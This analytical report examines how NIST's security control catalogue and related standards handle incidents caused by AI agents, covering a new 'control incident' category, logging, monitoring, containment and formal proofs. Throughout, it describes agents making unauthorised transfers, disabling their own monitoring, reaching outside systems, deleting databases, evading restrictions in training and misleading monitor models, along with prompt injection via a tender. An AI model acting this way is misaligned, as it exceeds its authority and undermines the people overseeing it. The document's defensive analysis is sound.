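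On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices define a new category, the "SI control incident". According to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be "explicit or implicit", but the operator must have imposed them to set the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

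The transfer from the tax reserve fits the category because the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples. Exceeding an implicit limit is enough, so it doesn't matter whether the company had a written policy on the reserve.

The supplier's tender with a hidden instruction to change bank details falls outside the category of incidents where the agent is the source of the harm. The agent does something the director never asked for, but it is following an attacker's instruction.

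The deleted emails probably fall outside the new category as well. Read literally, the user's request covered deleting both sets, so the agent followed its instructions and broke no limit on its task. Of Anthropic's three examples, the new category most clearly covers the calendar message, if it was significant. It may also cover the salaries, since barring the agent from the personnel system implies that it shouldn't know them.

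Leaving out prompt injection makes sense because the existing definition already covers it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposed separating attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. After an attack, investigators look for the attacker and warn other likely targets, whereas after a control incident they examine the agent's training, standing instructions and permissions.

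Responders often have to act before they know the cause. If the bank details in the accounts system have changed, nobody can tell at first whether the agent read an instruction hidden in a document, and the attacker may since have replaced that document. The early steps, such as revoking access and saving logs, are the same either way, so identifying the cause will be more useful for the final report than in the first hour.

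The idea behind the category is older than the agencies' definition. At the May workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, presented a scheme from its 2021 white paper that divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones and lists "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional. SP 800-53 also covers harm from within an organization, through IR-4(6) on incidents caused by insiders.

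The October definition still adds something because it covers unwritten limits and doesn't require harm. An agent that switches off its own monitoring and then finishes its job properly has caused a control incident, which a definition based on harm would miss. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

### Incidents that nobody can reproduce

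NIST published the findings of the May workshop in November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the workshop. The findings are their professional opinions, not measurements, but several directly concern controls in SP 800-53.

ExecutiveGov reports that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an agent can act differently under similar conditions. Suppose the assistant had a one in 1,000 chance of transferring money out of the tax reserve, given the exact input it received. An investigator who reruns that input 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the transfer, so a failure to reproduce it is hardly any evidence about what happened.

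Investigators need the original input to rerun an agent's task, but AU-3 (content of audit records) doesn't guarantee that they will have it. The control requires a record to show what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. If an AI assistant transferred $40,000 out of a reserve, for example, the record might state only that the assistant's account moved the money at 10:02 and that the transfer succeeded. It would omit the text the model had received, the documents it had retrieved, the version of the model and any requests that other systems had refused.

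An organisation can add all of these under AU-3(1), which has a blank for additional information, and the October practices indicate what to put there. The agencies want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces (the working text that some models produce before they act). They also want operators to keep rejected actions and, as far as an investigation needs them, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training).

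A company that rents its model can't keep the weights as evidence. Workshop participants noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records, and they called for contracts with audit rights, notification clauses and commitments to supply evidence. Preserving evidence can also conflict with privacy, because prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information and AU-3(3) calls for organisations to limit the personal information in their audit records. MeriTalk reports that participants saw the same conflict.

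Defenders of the catalogues can point out that IR-4 doesn't require anyone to reproduce an incident, and that fraud investigators have never been able to replay a clerk's decisions. They work from bank statements, emails and access logs. That is a good answer, but it makes the quality of the records more important. Investigators can question a clerk, and his colleagues may know what he was thinking. Eurasia Review warns that an agent's own explanation can't replace logs and the accounts of people affected. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the first model's faults.

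Before restarting an agent, the agencies want operators to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded steps. Replaying them avoids much of the problem with reproduction. If the company adds a rule that blocks transfers out of the reserve, it can send the logged request to the accounts system, without involving the model, and check that the system rejects it. But the test can't show that the agent won't find another way to cover a shortfall.

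### Activity that ordinary monitoring misses

SI-4 (system monitoring) requires organisations to look for attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use of a system. Its wording is broad enough to cover the transfer, but in practice monitoring tools watch network traffic, individual computers and logins. Workshop participants warned that these tools may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. Such monitoring works only if harmful activity looks different from permitted activity, and the transfer came from the usual server, under the right account and during office hours.

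The participants' main technical remedy was what they called reasoning-layer telemetry, which would record an agent's reasoning as well as its traffic. Similarly, under the October practices, operators define the scope of each agent's actions and then monitor the model, its scaffolding, the computer it runs on and the network. Like stating an account's purpose under AC-2 (account management), defining that scope is easy for an agent that only pays invoices but hard for a general assistant.

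The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no proper task would touch. A company might add a fake supplier to its records and raise an alarm whenever an agent opens the entry. SP 800-53 already has a control for decoys, SC-26. Canaries are more dependable than a model that reads another model's reasoning, because they don't require judging what the agent was trying to do. But they catch only agents that open things their task doesn't require, so they could have missed the assistant, which had good reason to be in the accounts system.

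If a monitor is also a model, the agent's output can mislead it. The agencies therefore tell operators to test their monitors by attacking them, and to assume that the output under review might contain an exploit aimed at the monitor.

An assessor would have trouble judging the result. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* describes a March 2026 NIST report that found that monitoring tools lack widely accepted standards and that logs are scattered across distributed systems. Under SI-4, the assessor can confirm that a company monitors its agent and test whether a planted event raises an alarm, but there is no agreed figure for how many harmful actions the monitoring should catch.

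### Containment beyond one machine

Responders usually disconnect a malware-infected computer from the network. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop, isolating a single host may not be enough to stop an agent that can reach many tools and services.

Suppose the assistant runs on one server and has already scheduled a bank payment for Friday and passed a contract to an outside translation agent. Disconnecting the server stops the assistant from sending new requests, but the bank will still make the payment, and the translation agent can keep using any token it was given until the token expires. To contain the incident, responders have to start from what the assistant was authorised to do. They must revoke each of its tokens, cancel its pending jobs and find out which other agents it handed work to. Participants called this authorization-scoped containment.

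IR-4 requires containment without prescribing how, so its text needs no change. A company's response plan may well need changing if its only instruction is to isolate the machine. The company also needs an up-to-date list of each agent's permissions and connections, because it can hardly compile one during an emergency.

Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected run and pausing similar agents. Pausing similar agents is sensible because copies of a model share its faults. SP 800-53 has a comparable enhancement, IR-4(5), which provides for automatically disabling a system when violations specified by the organisation are detected, but no baseline includes it.

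Automatic shutdown can disrupt services unnecessarily. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) considers existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for AI, partly because an organisation that can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to. If a shop relies on one agent to answer all its customers' emails, a false alarm on a Saturday could stop customer service for the weekend.

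### Familiar practices and a few new ones

The October practices are the clearest official recognition that agents create a new kind of incident, but most of the advice is old. A security engineer who had never worked with AI would be familiar with least privilege, lists of permitted network destinations, response drills, protected logs and rebuilding from verified copies. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies drew on SP 800-61 and referred to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, and to a joint report on protecting identity tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also included a section on aligning with SP 800-61 in its framework for AI incidents.

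The most novel recommendation, which the agencies call "training-safe recovery", concerns incidents that happen while a developer is still training a model. If an agent evades a restriction and completes its task, and the developer resumes training with that run counted as a success, the training will reinforce the evasion. If the developer instead penalises the model whenever a monitor catches it, the model may learn to avoid getting caught. The agencies want recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes. SP 800-53 has no obvious counterpart, because restoring ordinary software from a backup doesn't train it to behave differently. However, only organisations that train models need such a procedure, which excludes most users of the catalogue.

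For everyone else, the new category changes which events count as incidents much more than how to respond to them. This supports the view that organisations can extend the catalogues instead of replacing them. It gives less support to the claim that the catalogues were already complete, because a security team looking only for attackers might never have investigated the tax reserve.

### The organisations harmed

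In 2026, agents being tested at several AI laboratories reached outside organisations' systems. The October practices are mainly for those who train or evaluate agents, and CISA singled out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

An executive of the security vendor Mitiga criticises this focus in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that none of the organisations harmed was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects that the monitoring layers named in the practices leave out identity, meaning the accounts, grants and tokens through which an agent acts. The records of those accounts belong to the company whose systems the agent used, and the agent doesn't write them.

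OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of the events, and Google took about four months to confirm another. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so the evidence can be gone before anyone tells them to look for it. AU-11 (audit record retention) lets each organisation set its own retention period, so a company could comply fully and still keep logs for too short a time to preserve the evidence.

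Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, and the charge that the agencies left victims exposed is only partly fair. An agent that enters an organisation's systems without permission is an intruder to that organisation. The old definition fits, and SP 800-61 applies as it would to any other break-in. The agencies also ask laboratories to notify everyone whose systems were compromised and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. But these practices are voluntary, and a victim with no contract with the laboratory can't insist on either.

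The agencies offer less to the finance director's company, which uses an agent in its daily work but does not train agents and did not suffer a break-in. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to such companies.

### Plans for SP 800-61

NIST intends to fill part of this gap by revising SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The transfer from the tax reserve would belong in Part B. In May, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) had listed the roles AI can play in an incident as a target, a deceiver or a multiplier of someone else's efforts, none of which describes an agent that causes harm on its own.

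NIST also plans to examine its guidance on log management (SP 800-92) and on sharing threat information (SP 800-150), but has set no deadlines. It warns in Internal Report 8621 that conventional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The workshop's findings support "incomplete" better than "fracture", because IR-4, AU-3 and SI-4 all still apply and mostly need more specific content.

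A company can treat such events as incidents before the revision. IR-8 (incident response plan) requires each organisation to define which incidents its staff must report, so the finance director's company could copy the October definition into its plan now.

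## How NIST and other bodies are extending their catalogues

NIST began adapting SP 800-53 to AI in August 2025, preparing overlays of existing controls instead of a separate catalogue. In October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives two reasons for reusing the SP 800-53 catalogue. AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, so their security depends partly on the security of that equipment. Many organisations also already have staff and procedures for choosing and checking SP 800-53 controls. The second reason is practical and probably decisive for a large agency, but it is not evidence that the controls work on a learned system.

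### From a list of attacks to an overlay

For a workshop on 14 January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline that explains its method. NIST's staff work in three steps:

1. They take the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and look for SP 800-53 controls that address them.
2. They mark the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to the moderate baseline.
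3. They adapt the selected controls to a particular use of AI.

In the third step, they can change the requirement, fill in a blank, or add to the discussion, which is the non-binding explanatory text that follows each control. The first overlay will cover predictive AI, which estimates an outcome from past data. NIST chose two uses for it, forecasting when machines will fail and screening job applicants' résumés. The outline contains eleven sample entries.

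| Control | In the moderate baseline | What the entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Separate identities for training, running and monitoring a model |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Models, data pipelines and machine learning libraries in the record |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Analysis of how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| RA-5, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scans at deployment, after significant model changes, and at intervals the organisation sets |
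| SA-11(2), threat modelling | No | Tracking of vulnerabilities in models, data sets and tools |
| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | No deployment of models that miss the organisation's metrics |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat information | No | Lessons from earlier deployments |
| SC-5(3), detection of denial of service | No | Alerts for activity outside set limits |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Tests of whether outsiders can extract data about the model |
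| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorised commands | No | Checks of incoming data for commands |
| SI-4(2), automated monitoring | Yes | Detection of attempts to subvert the model |

NIST left the requirements unchanged in all eleven entries. Ten entries change only the discussion. The RA-5 (vulnerability scanning) entry also fills in a blank, though part of the inserted text is another blank for the organisation to complete.

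### AC-6 before and after

Suppose a company uses the résumé system. One program trains the model on past applications and hiring results, a second scores new applicants, and a third monitors the scores. An administrator creates a single account for all three, reasoning that the system needs everything the account can reach. This arguably breaches AC-6, which allows only necessary access, but the control doesn't explicitly require separating a model's training from its daily use.

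The overlay doesn't change the requirement, but in the new discussion NIST advises organisations to consider "unique, non-shared identities" for the programs that train, run and monitor a model, and to restrict each account to particular data, model files and computing resources. The company would then let the training account read past applications and write the model file. The scoring account could read new résumés and use the model, but not change it.

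An intruder who took over the scoring program through a malicious attachment could no longer replace the model. An assessor can confirm this by trying to overwrite the model file from the scoring account. AC-6 passes all three tests of sufficiency for that harm.

The guidance doesn't stop applicants from attacking the model through the application form. In NIST's example, the company updates the model after interviews and hires, so applicants' résumés become training data. Applicants need no access rights to submit résumés written to skew the next version, and the training account has to read what they submit.

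NIST names AI agents among the identities to which least privilege applies, and expects the permissions of people and machines to change over a model's life. An administrator can plan for those changes in the résumé system, because training and scoring are separate jobs with known needs, but an agent's needs can change in the middle of a task. The outline also lists SA-8(14), a design principle also called least privilege, for possible inclusion. NIST explains in the catalogue that each component should get only the privileges it needs for its "specified functions", but nobody has fully specified the functions of a general assistant.

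### Guidance and requirements

The sample supports the view that the catalogue is sufficient. NIST's staff started from attacks on machine learning, were allowed to rewrite requirements, and saw no need to in eleven cases. But predictive AI is the easiest kind to cover with existing controls, since a résumé scorer can't send an email or delete a storage volume on its own. The entries are also only examples. NIST lists 48 more controls that it might include, and asks readers to point out gaps, including any that might call for controls that SP 800-53 doesn't contain.

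The baselines perform worse than the catalogue, as they did in the comparison with the deleted databases. An organisation that relied on the moderate baseline alone would miss six of the eleven controls in the sample. The 48 candidates include another control from outside that baseline, CM-4(1). It requires a separate test environment, which Lemkin's app at Replit lacked.

NIST also assumes that an organisation has rated its AI system as moderate impact and has the whole moderate baseline in place. A small company that rated its email agent as low impact might never have applied AC-6 (least privilege), and would need to do so before it could use advice on applying the control to models. NIST intends to revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

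Some of NIST's new discussion text reads like a requirement. Agents have no agreed threshold to pass before release, but the entry for SA-15(1) comes close to setting one, because NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their quality metrics, which can include resilience to known attacks. However, each organisation chooses its own metrics and passing scores, so a company with a weak model can choose an easy test.

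The entry for CM-4 (impact analyses) states that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to cover that behaviour. This requires testing, but the entry doesn't specify how many tests to run.

For SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable for sensor readings, which have a fixed format. But if NIST reused the sentence in the volumes on language models and agents, it would repeat the comparison with SQL injection that David C of the UK's NCSC warned developers against.

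The method starts from a taxonomy of attacks, which could cause more trouble in the volume on agents because it doesn't cover losses like the one at PocketOS, which involved no attacker. The sample has one partial exception, SC-5(3), under which NIST wants organisations to prevent a model from overloading its own system through uncontrolled retraining. For agents, NIST could add a second starting point, such as the control incidents it defined with the NSA and CISA in October.

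### Predictable behaviour under SI-10(3)

Two of the 48 candidates are directly relevant to the dispute because they require qualities that critics say a learned system lacks. The first, SI-10(3), is an enhancement of the input validation control. It requires an organisation to verify that a system "behaves in a predictable and documented manner when invalid inputs are received", according to myctrl.tools' online copy of the text, *SI-10(3) Predictable Behavior*. In its discussion, NIST adds that designers achieve this by specifying responses that return the system to "known states" without harmful side effects.

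For conventional software this takes little effort. Under STIG Viewer's *Mainframe Product Security Requirements Guide* (2025), assessors examine the product's settings and record a finding if it isn't configured to respond predictably. Suitable responses include rejecting the input, writing an audit record and notifying staff. *Big Sur*, a checklist entry for a version of Apple's macOS from the security vendor Tenable, states that the technology "inherently meets this requirement" and needs no fix.

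The résumé system can meet SI-10(3) in the same way for inputs that ordinary software can recognise as invalid. If the company accepts only PDF files below a certain size, the upload page rejects a spreadsheet before it reaches the model. A PDF with white text added on a white background to raise the score is valid under that rule, so the control doesn't apply to it. The company could declare hidden text invalid and have software look for it, but that would stop only that one trick.

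What SI-10(3) requires of the shop's email agent depends on how the shop defines an invalid input, which SI-10 leaves to the organisation. If the shop treats any email below a length limit as valid, SI-10(3) is easy to satisfy but useless against prompt injection. If it treats emails with planted instructions as invalid, SI-10(3) covers the emails that matter, but nobody can document in advance what the model will do with every one of them. Software that always gives the same output for the same input wouldn't help, because SI-10(3) requires the shop to know how the system will behave before the email arrives.

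The best solution is probably to rely on the fact that SI-10(3) refers to the system and not to each of its parts. The shop can document that, whatever the model produces, the scaffolding rejects badly formed commands, the payment system refuses anything above $50, and a run that breaks a rule stops and goes to a member of staff. These are known states that an assessor can produce on demand. A learned system can therefore meet the requirement if ordinary software around the model makes the system predictable. The shop's claim does not cover the wording of the agent's replies.

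### Formal correspondence under SA-17(3)

SA-17(3) is stricter because it requires mathematics. The developer must write a formal specification of the interfaces to the security-relevant parts of a system, including their errors and effects. The developer must show "via proof to the extent feasible" that the specification is consistent with a formal statement of the security policy, and must also show that it is "an accurate description" of the hardware and software built. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space systems, reproduces the control's text in its spacecraft security guidance.

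According to an older explanation on STIG Viewer, the control is meant to have the developer demonstrate that the finished system faithfully implements the policy and that any additional code does not affect the behaviour the policy describes.

The shop's refund rule is simple enough to work through. The policy is that no order ever receives more than $50 in refunds. The specification describes what the payment system does with a refund request:

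```
refund(order, amount):
  if amount <= 0 or amount > 50 or order is already refunded:
      return an error and change nothing
  otherwise:
      pay the amount and mark the order as refunded
```

The proof is by induction on the number of requests. Before the first request, every order has received $0, so the policy holds. Suppose it holds after some number of requests. The next request either changes nothing or pays at most $50 on an order that had received nothing, so the policy still holds. The policy therefore holds after any sequence of requests.

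The proof doesn't involve the language model, so its result holds even if the model is deceived, out of date or different on every run. The developer still has to show that the real code matches the specification. For example, if two refund requests for the same order arrive together, the code must not treat the order as unrefunded for both.

Now suppose the $50 limit exists only in the agent's standing instructions. A developer could write a specification stating that the agent declines larger refunds, and it would be consistent with the policy. But it is hard to show that the specification accurately describes the model, because there are no lines of code to compare it with. Clean test runs only put a bound on the failure rate. The words "to the extent feasible" don't help, because they qualify the proof about the policy, not the accuracy of the description.

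SA-17(3) applies only to security-relevant components, meaning those the rest of the system relies on for its security. A developer can therefore satisfy the control by making sure that no security property depends on the model. This is achievable and worth doing for payments. It isn't always possible for the office assistant, because a fair summary of a long correspondence depends on the model, and nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary.

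Other design principles in SP 800-53 support the same conclusion. In its discussion of trusted components, SA-8(9), NIST advises rating a combined component by its least trustworthy part, and warns that adding layers of defence doesn't raise it above that level. On a strict reading, a model with a filter in front of it and a monitor behind it is no more trustworthy than the model alone. NIST allows exceptions where an engineer can make a reasoned case based on evidence, and the refund proof would be a good one. Under the principle of reduced complexity, SA-8(7), a design should be as "simple and small as possible", which is hard to reconcile with a model's billions of learned values.

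The 48 candidates include three of the SA-8 principles, but not these two. The list is incomplete and concerns predictive AI, so the omission may mean little. The same omission would be more serious in the volume on agents.

Defenders of the catalogue can cite a third principle, secure evolvability, SA-8(8). In discussing it, NIST concedes that a complex system may be secure in some new contexts, but that nobody can guarantee its "emergent behavior" will be. NIST thus recognised the problem before companies had agents. Its remedy was to plan for changes in advance, which is harder when an agent chooses its own steps.

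### Five volumes, with agents in the last

NIST will publish the overlays as a series of reports. IR 8605 will explain the method. IR 8605A will cover predictive AI, IR 8605B generative AI, and IR 8605C the developers of AI. IR 8605D, on single agents and groups of agents, is planned last. Organisations that use several kinds of AI can combine the overlays.

NIST at first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter of that year, which ended in June 2026. When NIST updated the project's page on 20 October, the page still listed only the concept paper of August 2025 and the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

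Starting with the simplest systems makes sense if each volume is to benefit from comments on the previous one, but it means organisations get official advice last on the systems that have already deleted production databases. Until then they have to choose and adapt controls themselves, and the results can differ considerably, as the selections by dig8ital, Patil and others show.

### What respondents told NIST

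NIST had meanwhile asked the public about agents in its January request for information. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents widely agreed that agents pose new security threats and that these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents. Respondents also widely agreed that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting.

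Wallsten and Lam reviewed more than 80 substantive filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, and found that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, were among those asking for this. Yet the filers treated agents as different in kind from ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine variable behaviour, delegated authority, persistent memory and long sequences of actions at machine speed.

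These opinions are compatible because one is about threats and the other is about the framework for responding to them. Prompt injection was a new threat, but the $50 limit in the payment system would have been familiar to any bank. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made both points in its filing. It said that access control and monitoring are old concerns, but that agents select their own actions, so organisations have to trust the agents' judgement as well as their execution.

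Extending a catalogue can also involve very different amounts of work. Wallsten and Lam found that the most frequent requests included least privilege, separate credentials for agents, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and a layer of deterministic enforcement. SP 800-53 has controls for all of these, so new discussion text could meet much of this need. Cognition, which makes coding agents, wants agents to run in virtual machines rather than containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system and an agent that exploited a flaw in that core could escape. NIST could add this advice to the discussion of SC-39 (process isolation) without changing the requirement.

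The respondents also asked for standardised evaluation, which discussion text can't provide. Respondents who favour extending SP 800-53 may want different things, such as common tests with a pass mark or a paragraph of advice.

The agreement among so many filings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many came from companies that sell AI or security products and from their trade associations, which asked for voluntary guidance. Firms that have already paid to comply with SP 800-53 have good reason to prefer adding to it over replacing it. Wallsten and Lam doubt that any one firm could shape the result to suit itself, since the respondents sell many different parts of an agent system. They are more concerned that NIST might adopt one company's design, particularly for agent identity, and that its competitors would then have to build to it. ACT, an association of app developers, warned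 that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

In the 2 June version of their digest, Wallsten and Lam add that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. If they are right, it matters less that most overlay entries change only a control's discussion. A company that gave its training and scoring programs one shared account could still pass a lenient assessment under AC-6, but a plaintiff could then quote NIST's advice against sharing the account in a negligence claim.

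### Other routes

NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework lists desired outcomes, which are broader than individual controls. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the version released on 16 December 2025, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The draft gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of these areas. This ranking would help a small company that can't do everything at once, and SP 800-53 has no equivalent for AI. The company would still need a catalogue to know how to achieve each outcome.

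Other bodies have written separate documents for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has its AI Controls Matrix, and ISO/IEC 27090, from the publishers of ISO/IEC 27001, covers threats to AI systems. On 8 December 2025, the European telecommunications standards institute ETSI adopted a full standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

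ETSI justifies separate requirements for AI by citing "distinct differences" from traditional software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. But it treats AI security as part of cybersecurity and draws on existing good practice, so its position is closer to NIST's than the separate document suggests. The standard has thirteen principles, arranged by stage from design to end of life. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reports that an earlier specification with the same title as the standard expanded thirteen principles into 72 principles that an organisation could track.

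Much of the list would be familiar to a user of SP 800-53, such as securing the infrastructure and supply chain, installing updates and testing. The principles mainly add explicit references to AI components. Principle 8 covers documenting data, models and prompts, whereas a company that follows SP 800-53 has to work out for itself that CM-2 (baseline configuration) should cover its agent's standing instructions. NIST's sample entry for CM-2 doesn't mention prompts either, but that entry is for a résumé scorer, which has none. Principle 13 covers the disposal of models as well as data.

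ETSI also indicates which groups in the AI supply chain are mainly responsible for each principle. That could help when responsibility is unclear between a customer and a provider, such as after an unannounced model update. A separate companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether an AI system conforms, much as SP 800-53A covers assessment for the older catalogue.

The ETSI standard's vocabulary is poorly suited to agents. It defines an AI system by outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions, and its list of terms has no entry for an agent. It defines guardrails as "predefined constraints or rules" that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, which doesn't distinguish a $50 limit in the payment system from one written in the agent's standing instructions.
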